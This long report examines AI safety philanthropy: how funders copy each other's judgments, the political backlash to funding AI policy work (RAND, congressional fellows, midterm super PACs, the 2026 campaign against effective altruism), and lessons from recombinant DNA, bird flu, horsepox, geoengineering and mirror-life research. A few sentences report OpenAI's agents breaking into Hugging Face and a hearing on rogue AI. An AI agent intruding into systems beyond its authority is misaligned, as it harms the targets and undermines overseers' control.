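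When the evidence is normally distributed, a group of any size whose members see only each other's choices eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their evidence. A group of 20 in effect uses at most a fifth of its members' private evidence. This result concerns the long run and assumes that nobody explains their choices. It suggests that funders would gain much more from exchanging reasons than from watching each other's grants.

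Something like this does seem to happen in AI safety. The recommender from 2021 wrote that existing impressions of organisations had a large influence and that recommenders copied earlier results. Usually only one person investigated an organisation, for a few hours, and some grants of six or seven figures had little research behind them. After FTX's collapse, Nonlinear shared applications with donors, some of whom read its recommendations and then let it decide for them.

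Some evidence from other fields supports recording opinions before seeing other people's. Harel and colleagues cite research by Da and Huang, which found that forecasters who give weight to earlier forecasts may discard what they know. Early mistakes are then more likely to survive into the group's final forecast. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety funders, unlike forecasters, seldom find out who was right.

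The Survival and Flourishing Fund could use its own decisions to test whether discussion helps. Its recommenders enter initial curves and revise them later, and the fund allows them to publish both versions. Comparing the two would show how much discussion brought their views closer. For the few projects with clear results, it could also show whether discussion improved their judgment. Timing matters more now that a panel of outside organisations also votes, because recommenders who see its votes before entering their own curves may follow them.

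### What new donors can join in 2026

Donors with new money from AI companies can get advice from Coefficient Giving and hear its doubts directly. Some former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund now make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. If a project they turned down applies again, they may remember why they rejected it.

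The Survival and Flourishing Fund encourages outside donations through matching pledges, in which its donors promise some organisations extra money for every dollar that others give. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025, and the programme is continuing in 2026. Someone who gives mainly because of the match adds money to a decision the fund has already made. But the organisation gets the extra money only if an outsider also gives, so the match can work as a second opinion.

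How much outside support an organisation needs depends on the matching rate it chose. The Flourishing Future Foundation could collect its full $270,000 from Tallinn once outsiders had given $90,000, whereas the Centre for the Governance of AI needed almost $2.8 million from outsiders to collect its full $696,000.

Other new programmes are much smaller. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* describes one in which Leo Gao gives $10,000 grants and asks for ideas that "others might be hesitant to fund". By the summer of 2026 he had made ten grants, mostly for technical safety research. Before he pays, he needs to know whether other funders hesitate because an idea will probably fail or because it is dangerous.

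The same announcement describes grantmaking.ai, which is offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Its first three reviewers already make grants through Manifund. The organisers also want to build the most comprehensive public list of AI safety projects that need donations. They plan to include each project's funding needs, track record, references and endorsements, but do not mention earlier refusals or why they happened.

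## Whether funding AI policy work provokes a political backlash

A funder can consult every other foundation about a policy grant and still misjudge how politicians will react. A fellowship, campaign or election donation may win support for safety rules, but it may also give opponents a reason to attack the rules and everyone who paid to promote them.

Critics make two accusations that are easy to confuse. One is that wealthy donors have captured government by paying for the staff and experts who shape its AI policy. The other is regulatory capture, in which companies influence rules for their own benefit. Critics say leading AI companies ask for safety rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Either could be true without the other. A donor with no stake in AI could have too much influence over Congress, and a company could get a self-serving law through its own lobbyists.

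### Whether safety rules help the companies that ask for them

One way to test for regulatory capture is to look at whom a law burdens. New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols, report serious safety incidents and ensure that their models do not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Start-ups below the threshold are exempt, so the law does little to protect large companies from smaller competitors. It could still favour the very largest companies over those just above the threshold.

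The leading companies also disagree about strict regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a campaign against it, while Anthropic has funded one in favour of it. The accusation is therefore more plausible against Anthropic than against the industry as a whole.

The blogger Zvi, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argues that companies trying to profit from fear of AI would not discourage their employees from talking about it. This is some evidence against a deliberate marketing plan, but a company can want both a favourable law and control over what its staff say in public.

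In a viral post in September 2026, Kevin Bass combined the two accusations. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund foundations that support METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, including Anthropic's. He also claimed that the same money pays for journalism about AI doom. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claims without checking them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Coefficient Giving's Berger replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

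Moskovitz no longer profits personally from the shares, but his philanthropy does. That is a reason for METR to publish its methods and for others to repeat its tests, though it isn't evidence that METR changed a finding.

### Fellows in Congress and experts at RAND

The accusation about donors reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI. The arrangement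 was legal, because a 1970 law lets non-profits cover such salaries.

In 2023 the critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. By 2026 the loudest critics had the opposite complaint, that the same funders wanted too much regulation. A funder could not have satisfied both groups by changing its policy goals.

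Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest if they worked on policies that mattered to their funder. Horizon answered that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That only partly answers Stretton, because a fellowship on the risks of AI will attract people who already worry about them, so it can shift policy without anyone giving instructions.

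A second story concerned RAND, a large research institute that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023), $10.5 million that October (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023), and then another $2.5 million (Open Philanthropy, 2024). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money at his discretion and put much of it into policy training and research on emerging technology.

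Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which introduced reporting requirements for developers. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) repeated the report and included a RAND spokesperson's defence that the institute exists to do research and share it.

A foundation paid an organisation whose staff helped write government policy, and the public learned this from reporters after Biden had signed the order. The stated purposes of the gifts don't mention the order, and nothing in these reports shows that Open Philanthropy influenced its wording. But a funder that gives a grantee millions to spend as it likes will still get some of the blame for what the grantee does.

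### Official inquiries

Within weeks, the House science committee wrote to the federal standards agency responsible for carrying out parts of the order. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) linked the letter to worries about research from groups such as RAND.

In a letter to Matheny that September, Senator Ted Cruz demanded an account of RAND's role in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also asked for the names of RAND staff who had worked on it and of any who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. He cited Politico's reporting and the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023, and argued that the order would protect established AI companies. He noted that Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic.

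Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of these AI companies. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Much of his letter was about an older grievance, government censorship of what Americans say online, and he saw AI safety as a new excuse for it. He would have had that grievance no matter who funded RAND.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists the centre's lobbying in Washington, its comments to federal agencies and a conference it was hosting with the British government. The complaint was mainly about European influence. But Jaan Tallinn has offered to support the centre through the Survival and Flourishing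 Fund, so an inquiry could have embarrassed its donors too.

Both of these requests concerned grantees, and the best-known inquiries of 2026 did not target AI safety foundations either. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the closest parallel, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authority to examine non-profits that oppose American data centres and have alleged ties to China.

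RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), a partisan account, describes a congressional inquiry into the funding of opposition to data centers. Three of the groups under investigation refused to hand over documents and received subpoenas. One chairman wanted violators to lose their tax exemption and perhaps face prosecution. Congress could use the same powers against a foundation that funds AI policy work.

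### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety donors and grantees belong to or came from. Dario Amodei had just published an essay calling for AI companies and the government to limit the pace of development, and the heads of several rival companies had endorsed it. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, argued that groups linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could weaken the United States against its competitors.

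On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo that had begun circulating in the White House that week. Its author accused the movement of valuing "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and machine minds over Americans. The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela as builders of the movement and notes that her husband, Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder imprisoned for fraud.

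AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls the document a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo, whose outlet had obtained a copy, reported that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it. Their account is more specific and closer to the source, so the memo is evidence of what Trump's allies wanted officials to read, but not of official policy.

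The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed version of the accusation, claiming to have found a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for slowing AI. Its evidence was a series of events after the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress introduced bills, 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The newspaper also linked the people involved through shared funders, former employers, old accounts on a forum for effective altruists, and even past romantic relationships.

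These connections are weak evidence of a plan. People who share a worry tend to know each other, and they would react to the same alarming event at about the same time without coordinating. Shared funding is even weaker evidence in a field with one dominant funder. If 70% of AI safety organisations had money from Coefficient Giving, about half of randomly chosen pairs would share it as a donor.

The newspaper's best evidence is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. The timing shows that he planned his publicity, but not that a foundation planned it or that anyone engineered the attack that started the sequence.

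### Election money

The industry group Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state laws, entered election politics first. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) dates the group's launch to August 2025 and lists Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its main donors. By that December, two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, had created Public First to support candidates who favour regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

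Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of this second network, on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The non-profit, which does not have to name its donors, passed at least $5.5 million to political committees that campaign for candidates. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* therefore concluded that this money came from other, anonymous donors. Anthropic's condition may have had little effect, because its money could pay for the non-profit's other work and free those donors' money for elections.

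Transformer's criticism is more credible because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is on the same side as the people it was criticising. Transformer noted that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its election committees, although it also funds a separate non-profit that does not disclose its donors.

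By September 2026 Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The table shows how the two networks did in the November midterms, with figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
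| Position | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of voters' views, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the winners it backed also disagree with it. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed the kind of state regulation its donors oppose.

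Bores lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on him as its rival spent against him. But the industry's conspicuous spending also provoked a backlash, which hurt the winners. Bores's defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. Another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

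Public First had more success with Democrats than with Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two Democrats who designed state AI laws, one in Colorado and one in California, won House seats with its help. If safety donors keep doing better with one party, the other party will find it easier to treat AI safety as its opponents' cause.

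### What voters think

The attacks did not reflect public opinion about AI. Gold cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Zvi quotes a 2026 poll in which nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In a Politico poll, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini (2026) observed in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. In NBC's election day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

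However, these polls measure opinions about AI, and a voter who wants slower development may still resent billionaires who pay for congressional staff. The polls also can't separate the campaign's effect from that of the hacking incidents, which were alarming people at the same time.

Voters may also agree with a policy without basing their vote on it. In September the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime, even after concern had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. When many voters support a policy but few care strongly about it, a politician has little reason to resist a determined minority or an angry president.

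### Whether opponents would have attacked anyway

To blame a grant for a backlash, a critic has to show that the backlash would have been weaker without it. Suppose a political attack does 100 units of damage and had an 80% chance of happening without the grant. If the grant raised that chance to 95%, it added 15 units of expected harm. Someone who looked only at what followed the grant might put the harm at 100 units.

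Much of the opposition would probably have existed without foundation funding. AI companies and their investors stand to lose money from regulation. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Public First also did not provoke the industry's election spending, since Leading the Future already existed. One of Public First's largest individual donors told Transformer that he gave money because of the industry's spending.

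The administration's attacks also have partisan motives. When Leading the Future hired a former aide to Schumer, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face", although the group wanted much the same light regulation as Trump. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety.

Coefficient Giving attracts criticism that has nothing to do with AI. Fox News attacked it over criminal justice grants that Open Philanthropy had stopped making in 2021, some of which went to groups that wanted to cut police budgets. The foundation replied that it had also funded the American Conservative Union, and that the work had coincided with a bipartisan reform Trump signed into law. But that group received $612,000, less than half of 1% of the $130 million the programme spent, which was unlikely to convince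 critics that the programme was balanced.

On the other hand, grants gave opponents much of the material for their attacks. Cruz could cite a sum, a recipient and a government document, and The Stanford Review could map its network largely from published lists of donors. Without the grants, opponents might have found other arguments, but perhaps less persuasive ones. Industry opposition may also have been partly a response to laws that safety donors had helped to promote. The strength of that opposition in 2024 surprised Berger, so funders evidently had not fully anticipated it.

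Funding therefore probably influenced whom opponents attacked and what they said more than whether they attacked. That may still be a serious harm if it discredits a policy that would otherwise have passed.

### Whether policy suffered

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. He revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, many of them unrelated to AI, so a backlash against RAND's donors is not needed to explain the decision.

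The small federal centre that tests AI models for safety has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Both problems began before the September campaign against effective altruism. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and Congress was asking in August why the reports had stopped. Earlier hostility to safety advocates might have contributed, though a general dislike of regulation would explain both problems just as well.

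Some advocates gained access to politicians during the campaign. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. According to Zvi, Soares said that when he met with one representative that September, about half a dozen others dropped in to ask how much time was left and what to do. An observer at a Senate hearing on rogue AI thought members of both parties took the danger seriously. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation probably did more than any grant to bring this about, and they may have hidden damage the campaign would have done in a quieter year.

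Better access does not produce a law either, because AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. An attack that persuades only a dozen senators could block a bill that most voters support.

### How one funder's visibility affects the rest

Opponents rarely distinguish between safety donors. The Stanford Review put Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX's Future Fund in the same network, although they have had different donors and ways of making decisions. When one of them does something notorious, the others and their grantees can suffer for it.

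FTX is the clearest example. Three years after it went bankrupt, Leading the Future ran an advertisement claiming that groups funded by Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information found the claim inaccurate. The attack relied on an indirect link between the two men. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest.

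A funder can easily leave such harms out of its calculations. Suppose a bold campaign is worth 10 units to the foundation that pays for it, but each of nine other funders loses 2 units in trust. The foundation sees a gain of 10, while the field as a whole has a net loss of 8. Sharing the other funders' goals doesn't prevent this mistake unless the foundation also notices their losses.

The danger also grows with the number of donors, and Anthropic's staff could soon include a hundred of them. If each donor independently has a 2% chance of causing a scandal in a given year, the chance of at least one scandal that year is about 10% with five donors and 87% with a hundred.

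Sending the money through too few channels is also dangerous. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that political money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" raises suspicion and galvanises opponents. He thinks it could put politicians off the whole subject, and reports that conspicuous industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and he thinks most of them follow the same strategy.

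His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the federal testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected this trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First's network, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

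Leicht admits that he liked the draft, but he doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the main groups on something else. That politician may now expect an advertising campaign against them for saying so. Because the pressure in this case came from the safety side, the movement could lose potential allies even if its opponents did nothing.

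He wants donors to build a wider range of organisations before the new money arrives, including some that can work with politicians the present groups can't reach. This supports the case for many independent funders, as long as they differ in their politics and contacts. A hundred donors giving to the same few groups would add to the risk of scandal without reaching anyone new. But organisations started in a hurry, with inexperienced staff and a lot of money, are more likely to make public mistakes that opponents can use against everyone.

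## What other fields learned from research that could cause catastrophe

Biologists and climate scientists had to decide whether to pay for dangerous research long before AI safety funders did. Sometimes a public agency could stop a project by withholding money, but in other cases a laboratory or a small company could go ahead regardless of what everyone else thought.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the result into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and give people cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight.

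Scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. The next year Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, the first could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses.

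Any well-equipped laboratory could legally have ignored the letter, but so far as anyone knows, none did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and kept a ban on the riskiest ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that institutions had to follow to receive its funding.

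Researchers mostly followed the guidelines. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used biological material that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed what it had made and started again. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to these experiments. NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared. By 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. The pause delayed some research by months and gave scientists time to learn, which is what a cautious funder hopes for when it postpones a grant. But because the danger turned out to be small, the episode is weak evidence that a voluntary pause can prevent a catastrophe.

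Some scientists objected that caution would hold back useful research. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that safety precautions would leave less money for grants and delay the control of cancer. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he thought researchers who believed in their mission should accept some risk, even if a few people died. Funders who favor bold bets make the same argument, that people also die when useful research is delayed.

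The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty banning those weapons, which came into force a month after the conference. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then used the new genetic techniques in a large secret weapons programme, which a pause among well-meaning scientists could not have stopped.

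### Bird flu and American funding rules

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses might signal a coming pandemic. NIH helped fund both teams' work.

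The US government's biosecurity advisers first assessed the danger when the papers were ready for publication. They asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed their minds after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers meanwhile paused similar work for a year.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such research for years, complains in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody compared the risks with the benefits before the experiments began. NIH's leaders publicly defended the work before the papers came out. One of them, Anthony Fauci, argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature and that experiments like these would help the world prepare. Wain-Hobson replies that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. Whoever is right, NIH was judging research it had already paid for, which gave its leaders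 a reason to find the benefits convincing.

The government acted more firmly in 2014, after its own laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful. NIH allowed some of the affected projects to resume and ended the pause in December 2017. From then on, such proposals needed an extra review, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

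The new review panel saw only a handful of projects and passed almost all of them. It could judge only what officials sent to it, so the important decision was usually the earlier one, by a researcher or a grants officer, about whether a project counted as risky. If officials send a panel only one in ten dangerous projects, and it catches nine in ten of those, it stops 9% of all dangerous projects.

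Funders also relied on grantees to report unexpected results. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed part of a grant to a laboratory in Wuhan, had failed to report promptly that a modified bat virus made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH said that the modified virus was too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have turned into it.

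A broader system was due to start in May 2025. Research in the riskier of its two categories would have needed approval from a health department committee, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The day before the system was due to start, President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and the suspension of dangerous projects. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the replacement passed with no new policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work.

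The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding experiments that seek any of seven results, or run a substantial risk of producing them, if serious harm to society could follow. The seven include making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and reviving an extinct agent. A single independent body must review borderline proposals.

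Researchers still make the first judgment about whether their own work is risky. But the independent body may audit up to a quarter of their declarations that a project is not risky, and a researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. These measures address unreported projects much better than the old panel did. Even so, if the body picks cases at random, at least three-quarters of false declarations will go unaudited.

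The policy's definition of a risky project can miss unlikely catastrophes. A project counts as potentially dangerous only if experts would expect the harmful result with a "non-trivial likelihood", and the policy excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, but a reviewer could reasonably call the pandemic highly unlikely and let the experiment pass.

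Others think the policy stops too much research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that ending some of the work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

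The suspensions of 2025 support that worry. Forty projects remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews, which are planned to start in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

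### Horsepox and the gap for private money

All these rules depend on federal funding. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety, and privately funded research mostly escapes federal oversight unless it involves an agent on an official list (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The 2026 policy does not close this gap, because that would require an act of Congress. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous work that others fund, but institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules. NIH has also proposed extending the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar to all biohazards, but they would still bind only the institutions it supports (NIH, 2026).

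Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid a team at the University of Alberta in Canada to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer exists in nature. Tonix hoped to sell it as a safer smallpox vaccine. Two leading journals rejected the team's paper, but PLOS ONE published it in January 2018 after its committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) said that synthesizing horsepox crossed a red line, because the same techniques could bring back smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall were less alarmed. They argued in *Biosecurity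 implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that such work remained technically difficult even after publication, which would put it beyond some of the people who might misuse it.

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that the others had rightly avoided. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Journals made the problem worse because authors turned down by one editor can try another.

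The case only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories had the skills to do the work, and it didn't need a public funder's approval. But Tonix stood to make money, so better consultation among scientists might not have stopped the company.

Public anger did not last either. Hardly anyone reacted when Tonix announced in 2020 that it had made a second relative of smallpox (Koblentz, 2020, *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*). Nobody has reported any misuse of the horsepox paper, but that is little comfort so far, because the information will stay public for as long as smallpox remains a threat.

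NTI's *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks* concluded that private funders and publishers must take responsibility for risk while government oversight lags. Firms that sell made-to-order DNA could provide another check, because they can examine orders no matter who funds the research. From 13 October 2026, the US screening standard covers sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that less than two weeks before that date, the government still hadn't issued the guidance firms needed to apply the standard.

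### DEEP VZN

Unlike the horsepox critics, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) could end a disputed project by stopping payment. In 2021 it announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme in which a group led by Washington State University would look for unknown viruses in wild animals and work out which might infect people. Supporters hoped this would give vaccine makers a head start.

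Critics warned that researchers might infect themselves while collecting or studying samples, and that the programme, if it succeeded, would produce a public list of viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued that thousands of people could then make such a virus. More careful fieldwork would not remove this second danger, because it came from the programme's intended result.

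USAID abandoned DEEP VZN in 2023, after senators and White House officials questioned it. Nobody can say whether this prevented a disaster or lost a useful vaccine. It shows that a large funder can drop a programme it has announced and praised. But the decision came almost two years after the launch, and it could not stop others from hunting for viruses.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with particles released high in the atmosphere. Bostrom and colleagues use it as a hypothetical example of the unilateralist's curse. In their example, twenty countries have the technology, nineteen decide against using it, and the twentieth acts alone, lowering the world's temperature by almost 1°C.

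Real disputes have involved far smaller amounts. Harvard scientists planned to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Donors to the Harvard programme behind the experiment included Bill Gates and Open Philanthropy. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. Harvard's advisory committee for the experiment recommended consulting the public first, and the flight never took place. Harvard cancelled the whole experiment in 2024.

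The opponents feared what the experiment might lead to, such as pressure to use the technology or weaker efforts to cut emissions. The two kilograms of dust could not themselves have harmed the climate. Supporters answered that governments might one day need geoengineering quickly and, without such research, would know too little about it.

In 2022 the founder of a start-up called Make Sunsets launched two balloons in Mexico that carried a little sulphur dioxide. He did not ask the government, and the company began to sell "cooling credits" to the public. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, but the company carried on in Nevada. Stardust, a much better funded company, raised $60 million from investors in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. It says it would use them only if governments asked it to.

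The voluntary check therefore stopped the university team that had agreed to it, published its plans and intended to publish its results. It had no effect on a company that had never agreed to it. AI safety funders could produce the same result if they refuse applicants who disclose risks while careless ones find money elsewhere.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through much of the living world, killing people, animals and plants.

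In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in Science, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had worked towards creating it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to build a mirror cell, partly with money from the US National Science Foundation, and gave up the work. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders say publicly that they would not fund such work.

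Some funders responded quickly. Open Philanthropy helped pay for an organisation that brings scientists and officials together to discuss the danger. In July 2026 the American government banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. But the warning does not legally bind private donors or companies. By September 2026 no government had made the work illegal, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was justified yet, as 虎嗅网 reported.

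The scientists compared their evidence before they went public, while in the bird flu case the main argument began after the experiments were over. It was also unusually easy for nearly everyone to give up the goal, because nobody was close to reaching it and no industry depended on it. The warning may still have given a hostile government an idea, and the scientists had to judge that preventing an accident was worth that risk.

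### How the cases differ

| Case | Who could go ahead alone | Whether a public body could refuse | Whether people would see the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Any well-equipped laboratory | From 1976, by withholding NIH money | They would see an outbreak but might not find its source |
| Bird flu | A few specialist laboratories | Yes, but nobody assessed the danger until the work was done | They would see a pandemic but might dispute its origin |
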